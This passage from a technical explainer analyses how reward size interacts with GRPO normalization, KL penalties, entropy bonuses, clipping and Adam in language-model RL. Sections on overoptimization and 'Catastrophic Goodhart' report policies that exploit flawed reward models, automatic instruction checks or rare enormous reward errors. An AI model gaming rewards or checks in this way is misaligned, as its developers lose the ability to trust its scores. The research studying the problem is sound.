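Setting a minimum value, or floor, for the divisor stops GRPO from magnifying tiny reward differences while leaving its scaling unchanged for groups whose rewards vary more. With a floor of 0.3 in the gambling example, a group of four safe attempts and four successful gambles pushes toward gambling by 0.08 instead of 0.50, and the average update now favors the safe action. GRPO code already adds a small constant to the divisor, but it is usually far too small to have this effect. Gupta found that a constant of 0.0001 left the reversals in place. To choose a useful floor, the designer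 has to decide how large a reward difference is worth learning from, and has to adjust the floor whenever the reward's units change. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch avoids this choice, but one extreme reward can then shrink every other advantage.

None of these changes removes the causes of the collapse into abstention. Che and colleagues propose taking abstention out of training. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. Its reward is

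$$\alpha Y + 1 - (Y - c)^2$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score from the forecasting example, which rewards an honest $c$. The weight $\alpha$ has to be greater than 1. Without the first term, a model that is right 30% of the time could raise its score by becoming reliably wrong and reporting low confidence. After training, the developer sets a threshold of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ and withholds any answer with a lower confidence.

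With this reward, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions on which it passed the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. The single 7-billion-parameter run ended with 94% accuracy and 98% of questions answered. A small predictor computed the confidence from the model's internal state, so the experiments do not show that a model can learn to state its confidence in words.

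The repair also depends on the normalization. Ye and colleagues showed that dividing by the group's standard deviation can distort the probabilities that a Brier score teaches, so a team that uses groups for this training should only subtract the mean. Because the repair removes $\lambda$ from the reward, the developer can change the penalty for errors without retraining, but the policy gets no signal about how costly an error is.

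## Weigh reward size against the KL penalty and the entropy bonus

If reward is the only term in the objective, its unit is arbitrary, and multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged. Many training runs add a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. Both are averages of logarithms of probabilities, so multiplying the rewards by ten doesn't rescale them. A reward can therefore be large or small relative to these terms.

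### Without a penalty, size changes only the speed

In the two-action example from the first section, the average update is $\alpha\,p(1-p)(r_A - r_B)$, which is positive whenever A's reward is larger than B's, however small the difference. An idealized policy that keeps taking this average update eventually chooses A almost every time. With a learning rate of 0.1, raising the probability of choosing A from 50% to 99% takes about 540 updates if the rewards are 3 and 1, and a little over 50 if they are 30 and 10.

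*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this collapse onto one outcome to the objective itself, and proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's probability of producing that outcome. The policy then settles on probabilities proportional to the rewards. It would choose A 75% of the time whether the rewards were 3 and 1 or 30 and 10.

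Another proposal, ACTDE (action-conditioned TD error), makes the policy stop after a fixed change, whose size depends on the reward. The usual advantage subtracts the reward expected in the situation, while ACTDE subtracts a learned estimate of the reward for the particular action. Once that estimate is accurate, the advantage is zero and the action stops gaining probability. In the simplest case, the estimates start at zero and each update adds the advantage to the action's logit, the score that the policy exponentiates to get a probability. The logit of an action with reward $r$ then rises by $r$ in total. If two actions start out equally likely, the better one ends up with a probability of 73% when their rewards differ by 1, and 99.995% when they differ by 10.

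This has been shown only in simple cases. In trials where a small transformer played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, PPO quickly settled on one strategy. ACTDE kept a mixture of strategies, but the mixture varied between runs and may have been drifting toward equal probabilities.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

A KL penalty gives a similar result by changing the objective. For one prompt, let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the policy gives to answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ the reference model's probability and $r(y)$ the reward. Training maximizes

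$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The second sum is the KL divergence. It is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, so $\beta$ is in units of reward per nat.

To find the maximum, differentiate with respect to each $\pi(y)$ while requiring the probabilities to add up to 1. This gives

$$r(y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \beta = \text{constant}$$

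with the same constant for every answer. Solving for $\pi(y)$,

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a short proof and notes that the objective is strictly concave, so this is the only maximum.

The reward enters the formula only as $r/\beta$, so multiplying all rewards by 10 has the same effect on the best policy as dividing $\beta$ by 10. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) makes the same point by dividing the objective by the size of the reward, which leaves the penalty's weight relative to the reward as the only setting.

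For two answers A and B, the formula becomes a sum of log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} + \frac{r_A - r_B}{\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model gives A 10% of the time and B 90% of the time, and A has the higher reward. With $\beta = 1$ and a reward gap of 1, the odds of A rise from 1/9 to $e/9$, or about 0.30, a probability of 23%. With a gap of 10, the odds rise to $e^{10}/9$, or about 2,447, a probability of 99.96%.

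| Reward gap divided by β | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 2.2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best probability of the rarer answer | 10% | 10.9% | 23% | 50% | 94% | 99.96% |

For any $\beta$ above zero, the policy has an equilibrium at which no action has probability 1, as *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows for a similar model. A real run may get stuck far from that equilibrium, as in the collapse into abstention.

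The formula also limits what a large reward can do. An answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, however large its reward. Answers with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference model.

At commonly used weights, the penalty is weak compared with a reward of 1. At $\beta = 0.05$, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. Almost any correct answer the policy could find by sampling would end up with probability close to 1. Raising the reward to 10 would hardly change that, so reward size affects the best policy mainly when the gap is within a few multiples of $\beta$.

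Repeating the training can have the same effect as increasing the reward. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* also describes a procedure that replaces the reference model with the latest policy after each round. If every round reaches its optimum, the changes in log-odds add up. With $\beta = 1$, ten rounds with a reward gap of 1 raise the rarer answer's probability to 99.96%, the same as one round with a gap of 10.

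### Entropy and temperature

Entropy, $H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\pi(y)$, measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* relates it to the KL divergence:

$$-\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

If the reference model gives every option the same probability, the last sum is a constant. An entropy bonus is therefore a KL penalty with a uniform reference, as *Advantage Matching* (2026) notes. With a bonus of weight $\tau$, the best policy in a one-step task is proportional to $e^{r/\tau}$. In longer tasks, the expected total reward from the action onward, including later bonuses, replaces $r$.

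The weight $\tau$ is called the temperature, by analogy with physics, where particles spread over more states as temperature rises. Dividing the temperature by 10 has the same effect as multiplying the rewards by 10. With $\tau = 1$, the best policy for rewards of 3 and 1 takes the better action 88% of the time. This falls to 55% for rewards of 0.3 and 0.1, and rises to almost 100% for rewards of 30 and 10. *Policy Optimization Reinforcement Learning with Entropy Regularization* (2019) describes the temperature as the reward scale of the entropy bonus and says that the ratio of the two scales determines how much the policy explores.

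*Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), which introduced a widely used algorithm for robot control, kept the weight on entropy fixed and adjusted the reward scale, treating it as the inverse of the temperature. On a simulated walking robot, small rewards left the policy choosing almost at random, so it failed to make use of the reward. With large rewards, the policy learned quickly at first but soon became nearly deterministic and got stuck with a mediocre way of walking because it no longer tried alternatives. The reward scale was the only setting that needed tuning for each task.

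A follow-up, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), removed most of that tuning. It set a target for the policy's average entropy and let the training code adjust the temperature to meet it. The temperature rises when entropy is below the target and falls when entropy is above it.

This cancels the overall scale. Suppose the target for a two-action task is 0.5 nats, which corresponds to taking the better action about 80% of the time. With rewards of 3 and 1, the temperature settles at about 1.44. With rewards of 30 and 10, it settles at about 14.4, and the policy is the same. The cancellation is exact only after the temperature has adjusted, so a sudden change in reward size can still disturb training for a while.

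Differences in reward scale between situations still affect the policy, because one temperature covers all situations and the entropy target applies to their average. The policy can be nearly deterministic where one action is much better than the others, and can explore more where the actions are close in value. Haarnoja and colleagues gave this flexibility as their reason for not fixing the entropy separately in every situation. In their tests on simulated robots, with five runs per task, the automatically tuned temperature worked well on every task, including those where a fixed temperature had required separate tuning.

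Some language-model training does the same with the KL penalty, adjusting $\beta$ to keep the divergence near a target. Multiplying the rewards by 10 then eventually raises $\beta$ tenfold, so the best policy does not change.

### Where the code applies the KL penalty

Two runs with the same reward and the same $\beta$ can respond differently to a tenfold increase in reward if one applies the KL penalty before normalization and the other applies it after.

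As Lambert explains, PPO usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at every token, and RLOO subtracts the penalty summed over all tokens from the reward for the whole answer. GRPO leaves the reward unchanged and adds the penalty to the loss.

In the 90/10 example, suppose that the KL penalty is subtracted from the reward with $\beta = 1$, and that training has brought the policy to 50/50. The rarer answer is now five times as likely as it was, so its penalty is $\ln 5$, or 1.61. The common answer is now less likely, so it gets a bonus of 0.59. If the reward gap is 1, the adjusted rewards are $1 - 1.61 = -0.61$ for the rarer answer and 0.59 for the common one, and training pushes the policy back toward the common answer. If the gap is 10, the adjusted rewards are 8.39 and 0.59, and training keeps pushing the policy toward the rarer answer.

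Dividing by a standard deviation after subtracting the KL penalty scales the reward and the penalty by the same factor, so their balance still depends on the raw reward. At the optimum, every answer has the same reward after the penalty, so all the advantages are zero. If the code normalizes the reward model's scores before subtracting the penalty, this removes their raw size.

**Added to the loss after normalization.** GRPO first divides the rewards by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$ and then applies a penalty of weight $\beta$ that it has not divided. If $\sigma$ is treated as fixed, the objective for one prompt, apart from a constant, is

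$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\,\text{KL} \;=\; \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big[\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\sigma\,\text{KL}\Big]$$

Vojnovic and Yun point out that the penalty therefore acts as if its weight were $\beta\sigma$. Multiplying the rewards by 10 also multiplies $\sigma$ by 10, so the penalty grows by the same factor as the reward and the best policy stays the same.

In the 90/10 example, the standard deviation at the start is 0.3 times the reward gap. If it stays fixed at that value and $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives the rarer answer a probability of 76%, whether the gap is 1 or 10.

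The standard deviation changes as the policy changes, so this is only the first step. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyses what happens if each round of training reaches its optimum and the next round uses the new standard deviation. The odds of success after each round are the reference model's odds multiplied by $e^{1/(\beta\sigma)}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of 0-or-1 rewards under the previous policy. The reward's size does not appear in this formula. In the example, the probability of success goes from 10% to 76%, then to 53%, and settles at 45%.

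Vojnovic and Yun show that GRPO's usual penalty acts like the KL divergence from the reference model to the policy, the opposite direction from the one in the objective above. The mismatch arises because differentiating an estimate of a quantity does not always estimate that quantity's derivative. Their formula for very large groups gives 59% for the rarer answer.

| Where the penalty enters, with β = 1 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 10 |
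|---|---|---|
| Subtracted from the reward | 23% | 99.96% |
| Exact KL in the loss, σ fixed at its starting value | 76% | 76% |
| Exact KL in the loss, σ updated until the policy settles | 45% | 45% |
| GRPO's usual penalty in the loss | 59% | 59% |

The last figure is much higher at the KL weights used in practice. Vojnovic and Yun cite a default of $\beta = 0.04$ in TRL, a popular training library. At that weight and with very large groups, their formula gives the better answer a probability of at least 99.8%, whatever the size of the reward gap, as long as the reference model gives that answer a nonzero probability.

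The KL penalty is also weakest in groups whose rewards differ least. If one group's rewards have a tenth of the spread of another's, its KL penalty has a tenth of the effective weight. A KL penalty in the loss therefore offers little protection when dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies a tiny length penalty. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch gives the KL penalty the same effective weight for every prompt, but it still cancels the overall scale of the rewards.

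With mean-centering alone, without dividing by the standard deviation, raw reward size again affects the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. With groups of eight, mean-centering multiplies the average push from the reward by 7/8, which has the same effect on the optimum as raising $\beta$ by a seventh. To recover the exponential formula, the code also has to correct the direction of the penalty, which Vojnovic and Yun do by multiplying each penalty term by the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old one's. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues' survey of ten GRPO-style methods, *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), lists a version from DeepSeek's V3.2 model that doesn't divide by the standard deviation and weights the penalty by that ratio.

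**When the penalty has no average effect.** The simplest estimate of the KL divergence is the log-ratio $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for each sampled token. A common mistake is to add this estimate to the loss, which makes $\beta$ almost meaningless. The average gradient of the added term is zero, for the same reason that a baseline has no average effect. The penalty then adds noise without pulling the policy back, so the size of the reward can't be weighed against it. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that subtracting the estimate from the reward instead gives the correct gradient on average, at least when the current policy generates the answers.

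They tested both placements on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using competition mathematics problems and KL weights from 0.05 to 1. With the log-ratio in the loss, training became unstable at several weights. With the log-ratio in the reward, training was stable, and the versions with correct gradients did better on mathematics and on science questions outside the training data. Training with GRPO's usual estimate in the loss was stable despite the estimate's incorrect gradient, but it collapsed when they moved the estimate into the reward.

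### Do bigger rewards mean stronger optimization?

With a correctly placed KL penalty of fixed weight, larger rewards make optimization stronger in the sense that the best policy lies further from the reference model. People usually worry that strong optimization will lead to overoptimization, where the policy keeps raising its score from a flawed reward model while its answers get worse.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied this with two reward models. A "gold" model stood in for human judgement, and a proxy model, trained on preference labels from the gold model, supplied the scores used to train the policy. As the policy's KL divergence from its starting point grew, the gold score rose and then fell. A heavier KL penalty made the policy stop earlier on this curve but did not change the curve itself.

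Since the optimum depends only on $r/\beta$, varying $\beta$ is a reasonable way to test the effect of varying reward size. The result suggests that larger rewards move the policy further along the curve without changing what happens at each distance. According to the paper, this finding could be particularly sensitive to training settings, so it may not hold everywhere.

The curve has a simple form. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score is approximately

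$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. Early in training, the gain therefore grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, which is how *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarizes the original result.

With one more assumption, this formula gives an idea of how much reward size could matter. If the reference model's answers have normally distributed proxy scores with standard deviation $s$, the KL divergence of the best policy is $s^2/(2\beta^2)$. Doubling the rewards then doubles $d$. Suppose $\beta$ happens to put the best policy exactly at the peak of the gold score, and the designer then rescales the rewards without changing $\beta$:

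| Rewards multiplied by | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, relative to the peak | 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Gain in gold score, relative to the peak | 85% | 100% | 61% | −30% |

Tripling the rewards would leave the policy worse than it was before training. The calculation assumes that the policy reaches its optimum, which often doesn't happen in real runs, and the original experiments did not test this scaling. Still, the calculation shows that making rewards too large can harm the policy more than making them too small by the same factor.

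Overoptimization can happen without large reward numbers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with no separate reward model. The same formula fitted the policies' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

### Rare, enormous rewards

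A KL penalty is a poor safeguard when the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the reward as the true value of an answer plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential function, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence from the reference model close to zero, but are no more useful than that model.

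Such a policy behaves normally almost all the time and occasionally gives an answer with a huge error in its favour. Suppose it gains an average of at least 10 points in this way. It could earn more than 1,000 points 1% of the time, or more than a million points 0.001% of the time. The cost in KL divergence depends on how rare those rewards are in the reference model:

| Reward above | Needed probability | KL if the tail is $1/t^2$ | KL if the tail is $e^{-t}$ |
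|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

Here $t$ is the size of the reward, and the tail is the probability that the reward exceeds $t$. With the heavy tail, larger errors let the policy achieve the same gain with less KL divergence, while with the light tail the gain requires about 10 nats however the policy obtains it.

Changing the overall scale doesn't make a light tail heavy. The danger comes from the outcome ratio, because the largest rewards are much bigger than ordinary ones. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the optimal policy's true value grow without limit. Larger rewards lead to better answers in that setting.

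To see which case applies in practice, they scored 30,000 random token sequences with two open reward models, and used one of them to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama model. The reward distributions looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous case. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points of reward, while its KL divergence would rise by more than 13 nats.

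This does not rule out the problem. Reward models' errors probably depend on quality, and a reward based on money or on a program's output could have much heavier tails than these models' scores. Kwa and colleagues add that training may never find the policies in their proof, and that reward and KL divergence are more likely to both grow. They are more worried about runs that hold the KL divergence at a target, since making an exploit more extreme can raise the reward without increasing the divergence.

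A bounded reward prevents this failure, and the ceiling on GRPO's normalized advantages limits the push from an extreme reward in a similar way.

### Bounding the reward

A designer can limit the influence of very high scores without clipping them all to the same value. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replaced the reward model's score $r$ with

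$$u = \ln\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r - r_0)}}$$

where $r_0$ is the score of a reference answer that is already good. Well below $r_0$, the new reward rises almost one-for-one with the score. Above $r_0$ it flattens out and never exceeds zero.

They compare an answer that raters prefer to the reference answer 99% of the time with one that raters prefer 99.9% of the time. Most people would see little difference. The raw scores differ by about 2.3, so with a penalty weight of 1, the optimum multiplies the odds of the second answer relative to the first by 10. After the transformation, the factor is 1.01.

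The transformation matters more when the reward adds up scores for several qualities, because a very high raw score for one can make up for a failure in another. Suppose one answer beats the reference answer 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and a second does so 99% of the time on one but only 45% on the other. Their raw scores have the same sum, so the optimal policy doesn't favour either. With transformed scores, it favours the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8.

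Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO at many KL penalty weights and had larger models judge the results. At the same KL divergence, policies trained on transformed rewards beat the original model more often than policies trained on raw rewards, especially when the reward combined helpfulness and harmlessness. With raw rewards, quality declined at high divergence, a sign that the policy was exploiting the reward model.

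Varying $\beta$ in the overoptimization experiments moved policies along a single curve, whereas this transformation led to a better one. Both results make sense if the overall scale of the rewards mostly determines how far a policy moves from the reference policy, and their relative sizes determine the direction.

### When β is zero

Many recent training runs for reasoning models have no KL penalty. Lambert writes that the penalty has become less common as training has shifted from human preferences to automatically checked answers, and that many implementations turn it off. Of the ten methods that Fontana and colleagues compare, four have a KL penalty, one has an entropy term and five have neither. They cite DeepSeek's V3.2 report as evidence that removing the penalty can improve performance in mathematics.

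Removing the KL penalty also has drawbacks. Mroueh cites earlier work in which models trained with a weak penalty learned to exploit automatic checks for instruction following. Shah and colleagues found that a KL penalty can stabilize training when the answers come from an outdated copy of the policy.

If the objective has no entropy bonus either, $r/\beta$ no longer describes the policy that training moves toward. The overall reward scale then affects only the speed of learning, and the Adam optimizer largely cancels even that effect. The amount of training plays the role of the penalty weight, which is consistent with the finding that a KL penalty worked much like early stopping. The number of updates, the learning rate and the measured KL divergence therefore indicate how hard such a run optimized, so the divergence is worth logging even when the objective doesn't penalize it.

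Dropping the penalty also removes protection against trivial reward differences. In the 90/10 example, suppose the rarer answer is better by only 0.01 points, perhaps because of a quirk in the grader. With a penalty of weight 0.1 subtracted from the reward, the best policy gives that answer 10.9% of the time, up from 10% before training. Without a penalty, the best policy gives it every time, as it would if the gap were 10 points.

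## Check what clipping and the optimizer leave of the reward's size

An advantage of 10 multiplies an action's gradient by 10, but the parameters rarely move ten times as far. PPO and GRPO stop reinforcing an action once its probability has changed by a set fraction. Training code often also caps the length of the whole gradient. Adam, the usual optimizer, divides each step by a running measure of recent gradient size.

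### The ratio clip

PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch of data. Let $\rho$ be the probability of an action under the updated policy, divided by its probability when the policy took it. For each action, Schulman and colleagues maximize

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\delta,\,1+\delta)\,A\big)$$

where $A$ is the advantage and $\delta$ is usually 0.2. For a positive advantage, this expression stops growing at $\rho = 1.2$, so the gradient beyond that point is zero. An action that started at 10% gets no further push above 12%. An action with a negative advantage gets no further push below 8%.

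The size of the advantage affects how fast the policy reaches the clipping boundary, but not where the boundary is. Suppose the two-action learner starts at even odds, takes action A once and then repeats gradient steps on that one sample with a learning rate of 0.1. The boundary is at a 60% probability of action A.

| Advantage of A | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps until the push stops | 9 | 1 | 1 |
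| Probability of A by then | 60.9% | 62.2% | 99.3% |

With an advantage of 10, the policy ends up almost where it does with an advantage of 1. With an advantage of 100, it overshoots, because the clip has no effect on the first step, when $\rho$ is 1, and doesn't pull the policy back afterwards. If the code takes only one step on each fresh batch, the clip does nothing. *Rate or Fate?* shows that even with several steps, the clip barely changes the average update when the steps are small compared with $\delta$.

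The clip also leaves one case unbounded, as *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) points out. When updates from other data make an action with a negative advantage more likely, its gradient is proportional to $\rho A$, with no limit on $\rho$, so the penalty keeps its full size and can grow. GRPO is more exposed to this than PPO because it gives every token of a bad answer, including the useful ones, the same negative advantage.

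On the seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues got an average score of 0.82 with $\delta = 0.2$, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average was 0.76 with a limit of 0.1 and 0.70 with a limit of 0.3. For language models, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that the upper limit affects the reward a run eventually reaches as well as how fast it gets there.

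GRPO also works with one step per batch, but the clip is inactive in those runs, so they don't show whether GRPO needs it when it reuses data. Fontana and colleagues rely on those runs when they suggest that GRPO may not need the clip. In *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025), REINFORCE without a clip collapsed, while versions with a clip performed almost the same as GRPO.

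In some newer methods, the advantage still affects the update past the clipping boundary. CISPO, which *MiniMax-M1* (2025) introduced, weights each token's gradient by $\rho$ and limits only that weight, so a token beyond the limit still contributes a gradient proportional to its advantage.

### A cap on the whole gradient

Gradient-norm clipping applies to the combined gradient $g$ of a batch. If its length exceeds a threshold $c$, the code shrinks it to that length:

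$$g \leftarrow g \cdot \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{c}{\lVert g \rVert}\right)$$

Suppose $c = 1$ and a batch's gradient has length 0.4. Multiplying all rewards by 10 raises the length to 4, which the cap reduces to 1, so under plain gradient ascent the step is 2.5 times as long instead of 10 times. Multiplying the rewards by 100 instead of 10 produces the same step.

The cap preserves the gradient's direction, so the tasks in the batch keep their relative weight. Suppose a database task contributes a gradient of length 5 and an arithmetic task contributes one of length 0.5 at right angles to it. A cap of 1 on the combined gradient shrinks them to about 1 and 0.1. The ratio is still 10 to 1, but the arithmetic task now moves the policy only a fifth as far as it would without the cap.

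### How Adam cancels the overall scale

Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, defined them as

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

where $g_t$ is the parameter's gradient at step $t$. The decay rates $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ have nothing to do with the KL weight $\beta$, and their defaults are 0.9 and 0.999. After a correction for starting both averages at zero, marked by hats, the parameter moves by

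$$\Delta\theta_t = \alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \varepsilon}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The length of a step depends mainly on how consistent the gradients are. A parameter moves by about $\alpha$ per step when its gradient keeps the same sign and size, because the fraction is then close to 1, and it moves less when the gradient keeps changing sign, because $\hat m_t$ is then small compared with $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$.

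Kingma and Ba already noted that rescaling all gradients leaves the steps unchanged. In January 2026, Fontana and colleagues applied this to rewards in GRPO-style training. Multiply every reward by $\phi > 0$. Each mean-centered advantage becomes $\phi$ times as large, and so does the gradient. Both running averages start at zero. If $m_{t-1}$ has grown by $\phi$ and $v_{t-1}$ by $\phi^2$, then

$$m_t^* = \beta_1 \phi m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\phi g_t = \phi m_t, \qquad v_t^* = \beta_2 \phi^2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\phi^2 g_t^2 = \phi^2 v_t$$

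and the same holds at every later step. The new update is

$$\alpha\,\frac{\phi\, \hat m_t}{\phi\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \varepsilon} = \alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \varepsilon/\phi}$$

Multiplying all rewards by 10 is thus equivalent to dividing $\varepsilon$ by 10. If $\varepsilon$ is already negligible, the optimizer takes the same steps, so with the same random draws the policy generates the same answers. AdamW, the variant that most language-model training uses, also shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, but by an amount that doesn't depend on the gradient.

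In the two-action example, plain gradient ascent moved $w$ ten times as far with the larger rewards, but Adam's first step is 0.1 with either set of rewards.

The result requires a loss without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, since neither grows with the rewards. A cap on the gradient's length can also break the invariance. Suppose ordinary batches have gradients of length 0.2, one unusual batch has a gradient of length 0.8, and the cap is 1. If all rewards are ten times larger, these lengths become 2 and 8, and the cap reduces them all to 1. The unusual batch's gradient is then no longer four times as long as the others.

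These conditions matter for mean-centering. When GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, $\phi$ has already cancelled before the optimizer runs.

### When the stabilizing constant matters

PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, sets $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-8}$, but Fontana and colleagues note that some reinforcement-learning code uses $10^{-5}$. The table shows how many times longer a step becomes when all rewards are multiplied by ten, assuming mean-centering, no KL penalty and a steady gradient.

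| Typical gradient of a parameter, $\sqrt{\hat v}$ | $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$ | $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 1.01 | 5.5 |
| $10^{-8}$ | 1.8 | 9.9 |

When $\varepsilon$ is much larger than $\sqrt{\hat v}$, Adam's divisor is almost constant. As *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) explains, Adam then behaves like gradient descent with momentum and a learning rate of $\alpha/\varepsilon$, so larger gradients still produce larger updates.

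Whether this happens depends partly on the size of the network. A gradient of length 1, spread evenly over 10,000 parameters, gives each parameter 0.01, and even $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$ is negligible by comparison. The same gradient spread over 8 billion parameters gives each about $10^{-5}$, which is roughly as large as $\varepsilon$. A value of $\varepsilon$ that is harmless for a small simulated robot can therefore make a language model's training sensitive to reward size.

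*Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured $\alpha/(\sqrt{\hat v}+\varepsilon)$ for the parameters of a 1.7-billion-parameter model during GRPO training on programming tasks. With $\alpha = 10^{-6}$, most values were between 1 and 10, which puts $\sqrt{\hat v}$ at roughly $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$. For gradients of that size, multiplying mean-centered rewards by 10 would lengthen the steps by 1% to 9% if $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$, but would make them 5 to 9 times as long if $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$.

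The default $\varepsilon$ can also be too large. *MiniMax-M1* reports gradients from $10^{-18}$ to $10^{-5}$, most of them below $10^{-14}$. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$, Adam would barely have equalized them. The team found that the usual settings could prevent training from converging, and lowered $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-15}$. Published lists of training settings often omit $\varepsilon$, which readers need to judge whether reward size mattered.

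### Momentum past the clip boundary

Adam's average $m$ includes earlier gradients, so a parameter keeps moving after the ratio clip has set its gradient to zero. At each such step, $m$ shrinks by a factor of $\beta_1$ and $\sqrt{v}$ by a factor of $\sqrt{\beta_2}$. After $n$ steps without a gradient, the step length is

$$\left(\frac{\beta_1}{\sqrt{\beta_2}}\right)^{n}$$

times what it was before the clip took effect. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$, Fontana and colleagues calculate that the first step keeps about 92% of its length and the fifth about two thirds. With the default $\beta_2$ of 0.999, these figures are 90% and 59%.

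This calculation assumes that the clip removes the whole gradient at once, but the clip acts on each token separately, and tokens inside the boundary still contribute. The calculation also assumes that the earlier gradients pointed in a consistent direction. Mukherjee and colleagues found almost no alignment between a new gradient and the accumulated momentum, with a cosine similarity of −0.007, compared with 0.997 when they trained the model to imitate example answers. The drift is therefore most plausible during repeated passes over one batch, when the gradients are likely to be similar. Larger rewards don't make the drift worse under Adam, because $\phi$ cancels here too.

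### What Adam does not cancel

Adam's divisor adjusts slowly, so an increase in reward size during a run affects the policy until the divisor catches up. Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Adam on Local Time*, analysed a steady gradient that suddenly becomes $k$ times as large. At the $n$th step after the change, the step length relative to its old value is

$$\frac{\beta_1^{n} + k(1-\beta_1^{n})}{\sqrt{\beta_2^{n} + k^2(1-\beta_2^{n})}}$$

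For a tenfold increase, this gives:

| Step after the increase | 1st | 18th | 100th | 1,000th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta_2 = 0.999$ | 1.8 | 5.2 | 3.1 | 1.25 |
| $\beta_2 = 0.95$ | 0.78 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A run with the default $\beta_2$ would take much longer steps for hundreds of updates, while one with $\beta_2 = 0.95$, the value used in *MiniMax-M1*, would hardly change. Ellis and colleagues addressed the problem by resetting Adam's step counter whenever the training objective changed. On a set of Atari games, this raised DQN's score from 28.8% to 65.7% of human performance. The reset also changes the step length when gradients don't grow, which may explain some of the gain.

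A single batch with unusually large rewards also keeps much of its influence. Suppose a parameter's gradient is steady except for one step when it is ten times larger. Momentum spreads the effect over the following steps, and at the default settings the large gradient moves the parameter as far as about 9.5 ordinary steps, compared with 10 under plain gradient ascent.

Adam does limit the effect of more extreme gradients. A gradient 100 times the usual size moves the parameter about as far as 30 ordinary steps, and no single gradient can move it farther than about 32. The large gradient also increases Adam's divisor, so ordinary steps shrink to about 30% of their usual length and are still less than half of it 1,000 steps later.

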